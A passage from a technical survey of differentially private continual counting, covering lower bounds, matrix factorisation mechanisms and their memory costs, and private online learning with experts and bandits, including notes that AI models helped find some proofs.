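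When δ is positive, group privacy adds a term that grows with the block length B, which limits B to order log(ε/δ) / ε. A larger limit *a* partly makes up for the shorter blocks and gives the rate in the second row of the table. For the mean squared error, the proof uses averages and variances instead of midpoints and spreads.

These results concern growth rates, and their constants are too weak to be useful for real streams. In the inequality above, the second factor is positive only when H is more than about 330, which requires a stream of roughly 10²⁰⁰ entries. Harrison and Leeman's general theorem assumes that T · max(ε, δ) is at least e⁵⁵⁰⁰. For a million entries, the theorem gives no bound, while the packing argument gives a bound of 2.5 at ε = 1.

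### The part AI played

Harrison and Leeman report that they used OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra and several of Google's Gemini models "to help discover key proof ingredients". They worked with the models interactively, starting from Bairaktari and Larsen's July proof, and also used them for drafting, figures and the literature search. They say that the models affected every section of the paper, that they spent significant time with the models making the arguments shorter and more general, and that they verified the results themselves.

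In *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Upadhyay (2026) gives the AI more of the credit, describing the September paper as presenting a proof by Astra. Upadhyay, who also worked on the 2023 lower bound, wrote this explanation because the original was hard to follow. Upadhyay fills in several steps missing from the September paper and concludes that the omissions did not affect the result. The explanation also covers why the proof compares quarters that don't contain J, which the September paper did not explain. Upadhyay notes that the proof uses tree geometry related to Bairaktari and Larsen's, and expects that a simpler proof exists.

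The version that Upadhyay describes used a different score. At each level, it marked two of the four quarters as more likely to contain J, and gave each block a score of e^(−τN), where N is the number of unmarked quarters on its path and τ is a positive constant. When the counter runs on the decoy, N has the same distribution as the number of heads in H fair coin tosses, so the average score is ((1 + e^(−τ))/2)^H. This falls fast enough to outweigh the factor e^(Bε) from group privacy.

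That proof gave a maximum error of order

log(Tε) · min( log(Tε), log(ε/δ) ) / ε.

Under pure privacy, this lower bound gives the optimal rate. For a fixed δ, it is only of order log T, which is weaker than the log^1.5 T lower bound that Bairaktari and Larsen had already proved. In the November version, Harrison and Leeman replaced the exponential score with the limited sums described above, which give the optimal rate for every δ in their table.

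## How far can the constant factors be reduced?

The binary tree mechanism's error grows at the optimal rate, but other mechanisms with the same growth rate add much less noise. With Gaussian noise and a million entries, the best of them have about one fifteenth of the tree's variance at the worst step, and a lower bound shows that methods of the same type can't do much better. Under pure privacy, the best known method cuts the tree's squared error by a factor of about 25 on long streams, and it is still unclear how much further the error can be reduced.

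### Counting as a matrix factorisation

Write the stream as a column x of T numbers, and let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Row t of A adds up the first t entries, so Ax is the list of all the running sums. A factorisation mechanism, also called a matrix mechanism, uses two matrices L and R with LR = A. It computes Rx, adds a column z of independent noise draws, and multiplies the result by L:

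L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz.

The published counts are the true counts plus the noise Lz. Multiplying by L is post-processing, so the mechanism only has to make Rx + z private.

The binary tree is one such choice. Each row of R has ones for the entries in one interval, so Rx lists the interval sums. Each row of L has ones for the intervals that make up one running count. The two simple methods are also such choices. Adding fresh noise to every count corresponds to R = A and L = I, where I is the identity matrix, and adding noise to every entry corresponds to R = I and L = A.

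The error follows from the sizes of the two matrices:

1. Changing x_j by 1 changes Rx by column j of R. The L2 sensitivity is therefore the Euclidean length of R's longest column, written ‖R‖.
2. For ρ-zCDP, each Gaussian draw needs variance ‖R‖²/(2ρ).
3. The noise in the count at step t is a sum of these draws, weighted by row t of L. Its variance is the variance of one draw times the squared length of that row.

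With ‖L‖ for the length of L's longest row, the worst-step variance is

‖L‖² · ‖R‖² / (2ρ).

The mechanism's error is proportional to ‖L‖ · ‖R‖. This product doesn't depend on the privacy parameters, so the same factorisation is best for every ρ.

At T = 2²⁰, the noise in both simple methods has a standard deviation of up to √T/√(2ρ) = 1,024/√(2ρ). *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* gives the exact variance for the tree. An entry can belong to 21 stored sums, and the noisiest count adds up 20 of them, so the standard deviation is √21 · √20/√(2ρ) ≈ 20.5/√(2ρ) and the variance is 210/ρ.

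### The square-root factorisation

Each simple method has one matrix with very long rows or columns and one with very short ones. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022), in *Constant matters*, split the cost evenly by setting L = R = √A, the matrix whose square is A. For four steps it is:

```
 1      0      0      0
1/2     1      0      0
3/8    1/2     1      0
5/16   3/8    1/2     1
```

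The coefficients in the first column start with f₀ = 1 and follow f_k = (1 − 1/(2k)) · f_(k−1). For example, the third row times the first column is 3/8 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1 · 3/8 = 1, which matches the corresponding entry of A.

The noise in the count at step t is

z_t + ½z_(t−1) + ⅜z_(t−2) + …

Each draw stays in all later counts, with a weight that shrinks to roughly 1/√(πk) after k steps. The last row and the first column both contain all T coefficients, so the product of their norms, which determines the error, is f₀² + f₁² + … + f_(T−1)². The k-th term is close to 1/(πk), so the sum grows as ln(T)/π. Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay (2025), in *Normalized Square Root*, calculated the sum as 1.066 + ln(T)/π, to within 1/(5T).

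For T = 2²⁰, the cost is 5.48 and the worst-step variance is about 15/ρ, compared with 210/ρ for the tree. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation falls from 87 to about 23, and the bound on the maximum error from the section on the tree falls from about 480 to 125. As T grows, the ratio of the tree's variance to this one approaches (π/ln 2)² ≈ 20.5.

The error is also smoother. Its variance rises gradually from 2.7/ρ at the first step to 15/ρ at the last, whereas the tree's error jumps whenever the number of intervals changes. Fichtenberger and colleagues give the example of a smartwatch that monitors a heart patient. With the tree, whether the watch sends an emergency signal could depend on whether the step number is a power of 2 or one less than a power of 2.

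### How close this is to the limit

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that, for every factorisation of A, the largest row norm of the left factor times the largest column norm of the right factor is at least 0.701 + ln(T)/π, up to a term that vanishes for long streams. At T = 2²⁰, this makes the lowest possible variance about 13.1/ρ, and the variance of the square-root factorisation is within 15% of that.

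Their normalised square root closes more than half of this gap. The first column of √A is the longest because the first entry affects every later row, so noise large enough to protect that entry is more than later entries need. Henzinger and colleagues divide each column of R by its length, so all entries have the same sensitivity, and then set L = AR⁻¹ to keep the product equal to A. For two steps, this lowers the error factor from 1.25 to about 1.18. For long streams, the factor is at most 0.846 + ln(T)/π, which gives a variance of about 13.8/ρ at T = 2²⁰.

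The remaining gap is even smaller for the mean squared error, with a constant of 0.748 for the normalised square root and 0.701 for the lower bound. These limits apply only to factorisations with Gaussian noise. For arbitrary mechanisms, the bounds in the previous section determine the growth rate but do not give a useful constant.

### Refinements of the tree

The square-root factorization needs much more memory than the binary tree mechanism, so researchers have also looked for ways to reduce the tree's error while keeping its memory use small.

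Honaker (2015), in *Efficient Use of Differentially Private Binary Trees*, noticed that the tree provides several estimates of the same total. For the interval [1–4], one estimate is its own noisy sum. Adding the noisy sums of [1–2] and [3–4] gives a second estimate with twice the variance, and adding the four noisy entries gives a third with four times the variance. The best combination weights the estimates inversely to their variances, at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Its variance is 4/7 of the original, and for long intervals this ratio approaches half. Honaker also used estimates from larger intervals, such as the noisy sum of [1–8] minus that of [5–8]. The usual streaming version uses only the smaller intervals and lowers the worst-step variance at T = 2²⁰ to about 113/ρ.

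The smooth binary mechanism of Andersson and Pagh instead changes where the entries go in the tree. Suppose the tree stores only the left interval of each pair. On the path from the root to an entry, each left turn enters a stored interval, so the number of left turns is the number of noisy sums that the entry affects. To compute a running count, the mechanism follows the path to the next entry and adds the stored sum on the left whenever the path turns right. The tree's worst-step variance is high because the paths to some entries turn left almost every time, and the paths used for some counts turn right almost every time.

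The smooth mechanism makes the tree slightly taller and uses only the leaves whose paths from the root have equal numbers of left and right turns, setting the others to zero. For T = 2²⁰, a tree with 24 levels of turns has enough such leaves. Each entry then affects 12 noisy sums and each count adds up 12 of them, so the variance is 12 · 12/(2ρ) = 72/ρ at every step. For very long streams, the reduction in variance relative to the standard tree's worst step approaches a factor of 4.

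The table compares these methods under Gaussian noise. Time is the total for all T outputs.

| Method | Worst-step variance at T = 2²⁰ | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 210/ρ | order T | order log T |
| Honaker, streaming version | 113/ρ | order T log T | order log T |
| Smooth binary mechanism | 72/ρ | order T | order log T |
| Square root | 15.0/ρ | order T log T | order T |
| Normalised square root | 13.8/ρ | order T log T | order T |
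| Lower bound for factorisations | 13.1/ρ | | |

### Generating the noise with less memory

The true running count takes one number to store, so almost all of the memory stores noise. The tree can delete an interval's noise once no later count uses it. In the square-root mechanism, every noise draw affects all later counts, with a weight that changes at each step.

*On the Space Complexity of Online Convolution* (Andersson and Yehudayoff, 2025) proves that this problem is unavoidable if the noise has exactly the square-root form. An algorithm that is correct for 2t steps must store at least t + 1 numbers by step t. The proof assumes that the stored numbers change continuously with the noise draws. Without this assumption, an algorithm could in theory pack any number of draws into two infinitely precise numbers, which no real computer can do.

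Memory use matters most when each entry is itself a long list of numbers. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (Dvijotham, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers a million steps of training for a model with ten billion parameters. The noise would consist of 10¹⁶ numbers, which would take about 40 petabytes to store.

Using a banded matrix, whose nonzero entries all lie on a few neighbouring diagonals, can save memory. Suppose R has b such diagonals, with the same coefficients at every step. The mechanism can then publish the running sums of x + w, where Rw = z. It calculates each w_t from z_t and the previous b − 1 values of w, so it can discard older values.

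This works well only if b is a reasonable fraction of T. Adding up the T equations in Rw = z shows that the sum of all T draws is a weighted sum of the noise in the last b published counts, with R's coefficients as the weights. If the noise in the counts were too small, it couldn't add up to the noise in all T draws. The worst-step variance must therefore be at least

T / (2bρ).

To match the square root's 15/ρ, b must be at least about 35,000 for a million steps, but the same calculation gives only about 170 for 2,048 steps. Denisov and colleagues used a banded matrix for recent noise and a simpler approximation for older noise. According to *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation*, this worked well in experiments but had no formal accuracy guarantee.

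Dvijotham and colleagues found a better solution for long streams, called buffered linear Toeplitz matrices. A Toeplitz matrix, such as √A, has the same value along each diagonal. If L's coefficients were 1, q, q², and so on, the mechanism could store one number, the previous noise, then multiply it by q and add a new draw. With d stored numbers, called buffers, it can combine d such sequences that shrink at different rates. A few of these sequences together closely match the slowly declining coefficients of √A.

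With numerically optimised rates, five buffers give a cost within 1% of the square root's for ten million steps. For the model with ten billion parameters, these buffers take up about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Even a single buffer can lower the growth of the cost from √T to T^(1/6). Dvijotham and colleagues also proved that order log² T buffers are enough to bring the cost within any fixed distance of the square root's. The square root has the lowest possible cost among lower-triangular Toeplitz factors.

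The approximation must not change the privacy guarantee. Dvijotham and colleagues choose the approximate L first and then choose R so that LR is exactly A, so the sensitivity calculation applies to the noise the mechanism actually adds. Andersson and Yehudayoff warn that the guarantee may not hold if a program calibrates the noise for the exact square root but generates only an approximation.

The square root also requires T in advance, because the norm of its first column, and therefore the sensitivity, grows with every step. Jacobsen and Fawaz handle streams of unknown length by using coefficients in R that shrink slightly faster, so the column norm stays finite even if the stream never ends.

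### Better constants under pure privacy

With Laplace noise, the cost depends on the L1 sensitivity of Rx, as *A Matrix Factorization Approach in Turnstile Streaming* (2026) sets out. This is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of R, written ‖R‖₁, and the worst-step variance is

2 · ‖L‖² · ‖R‖₁² / ε².

The square root performs badly by this measure. At T = 2²⁰, the absolute values in its first column add up to about 1,155, compared with 21 for the tree. At ε = 1, its worst-step standard deviation would be about 3,800, versus 133 for the Laplace tree.

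*Count on Your Elders* improves the tree by splitting each interval into k parts instead of two. The tree then has fewer levels, so each sum needs less noise, but a count may need more sums per level. Subtraction reduces that number. With k = 3 and nine entries, the count at step 8 can be computed as [1–3] + [4–6] + [7] + [8], which takes four noisy sums, or as [1–9] − [9], which takes two. The mechanism can use the second form before x₉ arrives because x₉ cancels out, leaving the count plus the noise of the two sums.

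The best choice is k = 19, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.124 · (log₂ T)³/ε², an eighth of the binary tree's. *Count on Your Elders* also proves that this error is lower than that of every Gaussian factorisation on long streams when δ is at most of order T^(−0.92). Following the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/T satisfies this condition.

That comparison keeps only the leading terms and uses an older formula that overestimates the Gaussian noise needed. For a million steps at ε = 1, the Laplace method has a root-mean-square error of about 34, while the square-root method with exactly calibrated Gaussian noise has an error of about 22 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The Laplace method has the smaller error only when δ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹².

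Arkhipov and Kalinin have since lowered the constants further. Their table gives the leading terms of the squared error for the main pure-privacy methods, each a constant times (log₂ T)³/ε².

| Method | Worst step | Average over steps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 2 | 1 |
| k-ary tree | 0.469 | 0.234 |
| Smooth binary tree | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| k-ary tree with subtraction | 0.234 | 0.124 |
| The same, averaging several estimates | 0.117 | 0.117 |
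| Arkhipov and Kalinin's factorisation | 0.0778 | 0.0710 |

They start with a small factorisation that a computer has optimised numerically, then extend it to longer streams. If C(n) is the cost ‖L‖ · ‖R‖₁ of a factorisation for n steps, they show how to combine factorisations for n and k steps into one for 2kn + n + k steps, with

C(2kn + n + k)^(2/3) ≤ C(n)^(2/3) + C(k)^(2/3).

The trivial factorisation for one step has L = R = 1 and cost C = 1. Each time we combine it with the current factorisation, the stream length roughly triples and C^(2/3) rises by at most 1. The cost therefore grows as (log₃ T)^1.5, which gives a worst-step constant of about 0.50. The optimised starting matrices lower this constant to 0.0778.

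The resulting matrices are structured enough that the noise can be generated with memory of order log T and total time of order T log T. For a million steps at ε = 1, the leading term gives a root-mean-square error of about 24 with δ = 0. This is close to the error of 22 for the square-root factorization with Gaussian noise, which requires δ > 0. The lower-order terms could change the figure of 24.

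### Can any factorisation do better under pure privacy?

Arkhipov and Kalinin proved that if L and R contain only zeros and ones, the worst-step constant is at least 0.168. Their own method has a constant less than half as large because it also uses other numbers. They left open whether such factorisations could also achieve a slower growth rate than log³ T.

Bhowmik and Hasan (2026), in *Costs of Arbitrary Real Matrix Factorizations for Pure-DP Continual Counting*, proved that every factorisation with real numbers has a cost of at least order log^1.5 T, so both the worst-step and the mean squared error are at least of order log³ T / ε².

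The proof splits LR into a sum of matrices, each the product of a column of L and the matching row of R. The size of each matrix is the Euclidean length of the column times the sum of the absolute values in the row.

1. No k pieces can approximate A very well. Whichever k we choose, the sizes of the others must add up to at least order T^1.5/√k.
2. The k-th largest piece therefore has a size of roughly T^1.5/k^1.5, and raising this to the power 2/3 gives T/k.
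3. Adding up T/k over all k gives order T · log T.
4. By Hölder's inequality, the same sum is at most T · C^(2/3), where C is the cost. So C must be at least of order log^1.5 T.

*A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves a bound that is weaker by a factor of order (log log T)^1.5. A fully automated system based on Google's Gemini models found the proof, and Lin and colleagues verified and lightly revised it. After they shared the result, Bulanek and colleagues independently obtained a slightly stronger bound, also with an AI-generated proof. The quantity these results bound also appears in memory bounds for algorithms that estimate medians and other quantiles while records are added and deleted, so the lower bound limits this approach there too.

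These three results apply only to factorisation mechanisms, but Harrison and Leeman later proved the same growth rate for mechanisms outside that class. The best constant is still unknown. The lower bound for Gaussian factorisations is also a lower bound on the Laplace error, because a column's Euclidean length is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a million steps at ε = 1, any Laplace factorisation therefore has a worst-step standard deviation of at least about 7. The leading term for Arkhipov and Kalinin's method gives about 25.

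## How does private online learning use noisy running sums?

An online learning algorithm makes a series of decisions and uses the outcome of each one to improve the next. Many of these algorithms need only the running sums of past losses, so they can use the noisy sums from the previous sections. If there are few options, privacy adds only a small amount to the total loss over a long run. It can add much more if there are many options and an opponent can react to each decision.

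*Differentially Private Online Learning* (Jain, Kothari and Thakurta, 2011) gives the example of a search engine that uses queries and clicks to learn which advertisements to show. Suppose a user's past queries about a disease move an unusual advertisement to the top of the page, and the user clicks on it. The advertiser can then guess what the user searched for. The search engine's decisions are public, so they need protection just as published counts do.

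### Decisions, losses and regret

In each round of online learning, the learner chooses one of N options, usually called experts. It then sees every expert's loss, which is between 0 and 1, and incurs the loss of the one it chose. This repeats for T rounds.

Suppose a clinic has two rules for predicting whether a patient has flu. For each patient, it follows one of the rules, and a laboratory test later shows whether each rule's prediction was right. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0.

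If i_t is the choice in round t and ℓ_t(i) is the loss of expert i, the regret is

Σ_t ℓ_t(i_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i).

Suppose rule A is wrong for 20 of 100 patients and rule B for 35. If the clinic switches between the rules and follows a wrong prediction 26 times, its regret is 26 − 20 = 6. An algorithm is useful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average loss then approaches that of the best expert.

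Always following the expert with the lowest total loss so far can fail badly. Suppose rule A is wrong for every odd-numbered patient and rule B for every even-numbered one, and the clinic chooses A when the totals are equal. The clinic then follows the wrong rule every time, making 1,000 mistakes after 1,000 patients. Each rule has made only 500, so the clinic's regret is 500.

Follow-the-regularised-leader avoids this by changing its decision more gradually. Let L_(t−1) be the list of the experts' total losses before round t, and let x be a list of probabilities for choosing them. The algorithm uses the x that minimises

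η · ⟨x, L_(t−1)⟩ + R(x),

where ⟨x, L⟩ = x₁L₁ + … + x_N L_N is the expected total loss. The learning rate η controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to past losses, and the regulariser R discourages extreme decisions. With R(x) = Σ x_i ln x_i, each expert's probability is proportional to e^(−ηL_i), a method known as multiplicative weights. At η = 0.07, the clinic's regret in the example falls from 500 to about 9. For the best η, the regret is at most of order √(T log N) on any sequence of losses.

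### Private decisions from noisy sums

The algorithm uses the data only through L_(t−1), a list of N running sums, so the clinic can run a binary tree for each rule and give the algorithm the noisy totals. The algorithm's decisions are then post-processing of those totals, so the whole sequence of decisions has the same privacy guarantee as the totals.

Changing one patient's record can change the losses of all N experts in that round. Each total therefore needs N times as much Laplace noise as a single count. Gaussian noise only has to be √N times as large, because the L2 sensitivity grows as √N.

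Dwork and colleagues gave the first algorithm of this kind in 2010. It uses a method called follow the perturbed leader, which subtracts a random amount from each expert's total loss and chooses the expert with the lowest result. They replaced the exact totals with private counters and showed that this adds a term of order log N · log^1.5 T / ε to the regret.

The guarantee protects only one loss of one expert. If a patient's record affects all N losses, basic composition gives a total of Nε. Protecting the whole record at ε therefore requires running each counter at ε/N, which multiplies the added term by N.

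### When earlier outputs affect later losses

Online learning also covers decisions that are numbers or lists of numbers. Suppose the clinic predicts each patient's waiting time as x_t, the true time is y_t, and the loss is f_t(x_t) = (x_t − y_t)². An algorithm can replace this loss with its slope at the current decision, g_t = 2(x_t − y_t). The loss is convex, so its graph never falls below its tangent line, and for any fixed decision u,

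f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u).

Low regret on these linear losses therefore guarantees low regret on the original ones. In several dimensions the slope becomes a gradient, and the algorithm needs only the running sum of past gradients.

But g_t depends on x_t, which depends on the noise in earlier sums. If y₅ changes, then g₅ changes, and so may x₆ and g₆. The two gradient streams can differ at every later step, even though only one patient's record has changed.

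The guarantee still holds, because the tree mechanism remains private when later entries depend on earlier outputs. The noisy interval sums determine all the decisions, so if we fix those sums, x₆ is the same on both datasets. g₆ is also the same, because y₆ has not changed. Only the intervals that contain step 5 then have different true sums, so the noise only needs to be scaled to the largest possible change in a gradient.

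Raskhodnikova and colleagues explicitly defined this type of privacy, using the game with two possible entries described in the section on the tree. They note that earlier work on online learning had relied on it implicitly. Ordinary adaptive composition is not enough to prove it for every mechanism, because a continual mechanism can reuse a random draw at many steps.

Some mechanisms are private only if the stream is fixed in advance. For example, suppose a mechanism publishes a random whole number between 1 and a billion at the first step. If a later entry equals that number, the mechanism reveals the entire stream. Otherwise, it publishes nothing else. On a fixed stream of 1,000 entries, the chance of a match is at most one in a million, so the mechanism is (0, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private. But anyone who can choose an entry after seeing the number can submit that number and learn the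 entire stream.

Raskhodnikova and colleagues report that Denisov and colleagues constructed a separate example of this failure in 2022. Denisov and colleagues also proved that mechanisms that add Gaussian noise, including improved versions of the binary tree mechanism, remain private on adaptive streams.

### Noise in the decisions or in the sums

Jain and colleagues first developed a general method that does not use a tree. It runs an ordinary online algorithm, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each decision, moves the result back into the allowed range if necessary, and publishes it. The algorithm keeps the exact decision for its next update, so errors do not build up from one step to the next.

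The method requires that changing one past loss moves the decision at step t by at most order 1/t. An average, for example, meets this requirement because each of its t numbers has weight 1/t. Adding up the ε values over T decisions would require noise of order T/t, which is too much to be useful. Jain and colleagues used an argument similar to advanced composition to reduce the noise to order √T/t, ignoring logarithms. Over all T steps, this noise adds up to about √T · log T.

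Their main results are for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Without privacy, the regret for these losses grows only as log T, so an increase to about √T is large.

For quadratic losses, including those in linear regression, Jain and colleagues used noisy running sums to get regret of order log^1.5 T. In the waiting-time example, the best fixed prediction is the running sum of past waiting times divided by their number. At any one step t, the tree's noise in the sum is of order log^1.5 T / ε, so the noise in the prediction is of order log^1.5 T / (εt), much less than √T/t.

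Smith and Thakurta extended the use of running sums to all strongly convex losses in 2013. *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning* (Agarwal and Singh, 2017) gives their method's regret as order log^2.5 T / ε for these losses and about √T / ε for general convex losses, so 1/ε still multiplied the main term.

### Paying for the noise once

A simple calculation shows where this multiplication comes from. Suppose that decisions and gradients are vectors of length at most 1, and the algorithm chooses roughly −η times the sum of past gradients. Without noise, its regret is of order 1/η + ηT. Noise of length r in the sum moves each decision by ηr, which can cost up to ηr per round, or ηrT in total. With the best η, the regret is of order

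√(T · (1 + r)).

The noise multiplies the √T regret by about √r. In d dimensions, Gaussian tree noise has a length r of about √d/ε, ignoring logarithms, so the regret is about d^(1/4) · √(T/ε). *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives this rate for a method that Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues published in 2021.

Agarwal and Singh avoided the multiplication for linear losses. They first changed the tree so that the noise has the same distribution at every step. In an ordinary tree, some totals contain more noise draws than others, so their version adds draws until every total contains the same number.

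They then compared the algorithm with an imaginary one that draws noise Z once, before the first round, and uses it in every total:

1. The expected loss in round t depends only on the distribution of the noise in that round. It doesn't matter how the noise in different rounds is related.
2. The real and imaginary algorithms therefore have the same expected total loss.
3. In the imaginary algorithm, Z acts like one extra list of losses that arrived before round 1. It does not change between rounds, so it never makes the decisions jump.
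4. Z therefore adds at most the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of ⟨Z, x⟩. For vectors of length at most 1, this is 2r.

The imaginary algorithm is not private, but this doesn't matter because it never has to be run. The real algorithm's regret is of order √T + r instead of √(T · (1 + r)). With T = 1,000,000 rounds and r = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 1,100 instead of 10,000.

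Dwork and colleagues had used the same idea in 2010 for their perturbed-leader algorithm. Agarwal and Singh applied it to follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms in general, which lets the regulariser suit the shape of the decision set. This table gives their bounds under pure privacy, omitting constants and, in the earlier bounds, some logarithms. N is the number of experts or dimensions.

| Decisions | Earlier private bound | Agarwal and Singh | Without privacy |
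|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | √(T log N) / ε | √(T log N) + N log N · log² T / ε | √(T log N) |
| Vectors of length at most 1 | √(NT) / ε | √T + N log² T / ε | √T |
| Vectors with entries from −1 to 1 | √(NT) / ε | √(NT) + N log² T / ε | √(NT) |

The total loss in the last row is at most about T, so the earlier bound is useful only when T exceeds N/ε², which is 10,000 rounds for N = 100 and ε = 0.1. The new bound becomes useful after about N/ε = 1,000 rounds, ignoring logarithms.

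Agarwal and Singh describe privacy as free in this setting because the added term grows much more slowly than √T. The added term can still exceed √(T ln N) for many rounds. With ten experts, about a million rounds and ε = 1, the Laplace tree's noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 1,330, ten times that for a single count. The added term is the expected gap between the largest and smallest of ten such draws, which is about 4,100, while √(T ln N) is about 1,550. After a billion rounds, the added term is about 7,400 and √(T ln N) is about 50,000. Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the added term at a million rounds to about 850.

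The comparison with the imaginary algorithm requires losses that do not depend on earlier decisions, because the two algorithms may face different losses if an opponent can react to each decision. Asi and colleagues list the bound for experts as valid against such opponents too, but Agarwal and Singh's proof is for a fixed sequence of losses.

### When the learner sees only one loss

In bandit problems, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. For example, a clinic learns how a patient responded to the treatment it chose, but not how the patient would have responded to the others. Agarwal and Singh credit Smith and Thakurta with a regret bound of about N · T^(2/3) / ε for this problem.

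Agarwal and Singh's own method adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each observed loss and gives the result to an ordinary bandit algorithm, without using a tree. One patient's data affects one noisy loss, and all later decisions use only the noisy losses, so the whole sequence is ε-differentially private. The noise averages to zero, so the expected regret is the same on the noisy losses as on the true ones.

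The noisy losses are larger, however, with a typical size of 1/ε when ε is small, and the ordinary algorithm's regret grows in proportion. The resulting bound is of order

√(NT · log T · log N) / ε.

With ten treatments, a million rounds and ε = 1, this bound is about 18,000, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 for the earlier bound. Tossou and Dimitrakakis independently found a bound with the same dependence on T and ε. In this setting, the main term is divided by ε. Agarwal and Singh left open whether the effect of privacy could be a separate added term instead.

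### Many experts and few switches

Noisy totals work badly when there are very many experts. With a million experts and about a million rounds, Gaussian tree noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would add about 850,000 to the regret bound, close to the largest possible regret.

Multiplicative weights can also be private without noisy totals, because its choices are already random. Changing one past loss changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e^(2η), so each choice is 2η-private. Advanced composition over T choices then limits η to about ε/√(T log(1/δ)), and the regret is of order

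√(T log(1/δ)) · log N / ε.

*Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) credits this bound to Jain and Thakurta (2014), while Asi and colleagues quote it with √log N in place of log N. In the example with a million experts, the bound is about 150,000. It now depends on the number of experts only through the logarithm, but the factor for privacy again multiplies √T.

Asi and colleagues reduced this problem by making fewer random choices. Their algorithm builds on the shrinking dartboard, a method that Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler published in 2010. After the current expert incurs a loss of ℓ, the learner keeps that expert with probability (1 − η)^ℓ and otherwise chooses again using the current weights. In every round, the learner uses each expert with the same probability as under multiplicative weights, but it rarely switches, so each new choice can use more of the privacy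 budget.

This is not yet private, because the learner never switches when its expert has a loss of 0, so a switch would reveal that the loss was positive. The private version therefore also makes a new choice with probability p in every round, regardless of the data. With a million rounds, p is 0.001 under pure privacy and about 0.004 under approximate privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶. This gives about 1,000 or 4,200 forced choices, respectively, instead of a million.

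Switching rarely is also a weakness, because an opponent who can see which expert the learner is using can give that expert a loss in every round until the next switch. The regret bounds therefore require losses fixed in advance, although the privacy guarantee holds even if they are not.

Asi and colleagues' algorithm needs even fewer updates if the losses are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. It then updates only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the losses since the last update. A million rounds require about 20 updates, and each loss affects only one of them.

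The table shows how much the source of the losses matters. It gives the growth of the regret for experts, without constants.

| Source of the losses | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | √(T log N) + log N · log T / ε | The same |
| Fixed in advance | √T · log N / ε | √(T log N) + T^(1/3) · log N · log(T/δ) / ε^(2/3) |
| An opponent who reacts to each decision | Order T if N ≥ 2T and ε ≤ 1/10 | √(T log(1/δ)) · log N / ε |

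The second bound for losses fixed in advance comes from a 2024 paper by Asi, Koren, Liu and Talwar. Ignoring logarithmic factors, privacy barely worsens this bound as long as ε is well above T^(−1/4), or about 0.03 for a million rounds. The threshold for the earlier algorithm was T^(−1/6), or 0.1. With few experts, the tree gives a better bound under pure privacy than the one in the table.

These rates are a poor guide to regret in shorter runs. With the learning rate from Asi and colleagues' 2022 proof, the regret bound is over 130,000 for a million experts, a million rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. That is only slightly below the 150,000 above, although the growth rate is much lower.

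All these bounds compare the learner with a single expert. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) gives the first private algorithms that compete with a changing sequence of experts, which suits problems where the best expert changes over time. Its algorithm for losses fixed in advance is impractical because the number of experts it constructs is exponential in T.

### Opponents who react

Without privacy, regret has the same optimal growth rate whether or not the opponent can react to the learner, but Asi and colleagues proved that the rates differ greatly with privacy. If there are at least 2T experts and ε is at most 1/10, an opponent that reacts can force every purely private learner to have regret of order T. They proved the same under approximate privacy for ε below about 1/(√T · log T).

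The proof for approximate privacy turns a good learner into an attack on a dataset. Suppose each person in the dataset has answered many yes-or-no questions, and everyone gave the same answer to some of them. The opponent creates two experts for each question, one for "yes" and one for "no". In each round, it picks a random person and gives a loss of 1 to every expert that disagrees with that person's answer.

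The learner can avoid losses by finding an expert that matches a unanimous answer. But once it does, the opponent gives both experts for that question a loss of 1 in all later rounds, so the learner has to find the answer to another question. To keep its regret low, the learner must reveal the answers to most of the unanimous questions, which differential privacy does not allow at such a small ε. An opponent who had to fix the losses in advance would not know which questions' experts to penalize.

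For a moderate ε such as 1, this left a large gap between the upper and lower bounds under approximate privacy. Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, closed most of it. For ε ≤ 1, δ ≤ 1/T³ and at least 2T experts, they proved that a reacting opponent can force a regret of order

√T / (ε log T),

or T if that is smaller. This matches the upper bound in the table apart from logarithms. Against such an opponent with this many experts, the privacy cost must multiply √T.

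This follows from the earlier result for very small ε. Suppose a learner has regret at most R at a moderate ε. A second learner passes each list of losses to the first with probability q and otherwise passes on zeros. One person's data then reaches the first learner only with probability q, so the privacy parameter falls to about qε, while the regret rises to at most R/q. If q is about 1/(ε√T), ignoring logarithmic factors, the privacy parameter is small enough for the earlier result to apply. R/q must then be of order T, so R must be of order √T / ε.

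### When the best expert makes few mistakes

A regret of √T is not very useful if the best expert has a much smaller total loss. Suppose the best of the clinic's rules makes 100 mistakes in a million rounds. A regret of 1,000 would mean the clinic makes 11 times as many mistakes as that rule. Without privacy, multiplicative weights can achieve a regret of order √(L* log N) + log N, where L* is the best expert's total loss. It uses a higher learning rate when L* is small, but this also makes each choice less private.

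Li and Ye gave the first private algorithm whose regret grows as √L*, apart from logarithms, for losses fixed in advance. Under pure privacy, its main term is

(√(log N · log T) + log N) · √(L*/ε).

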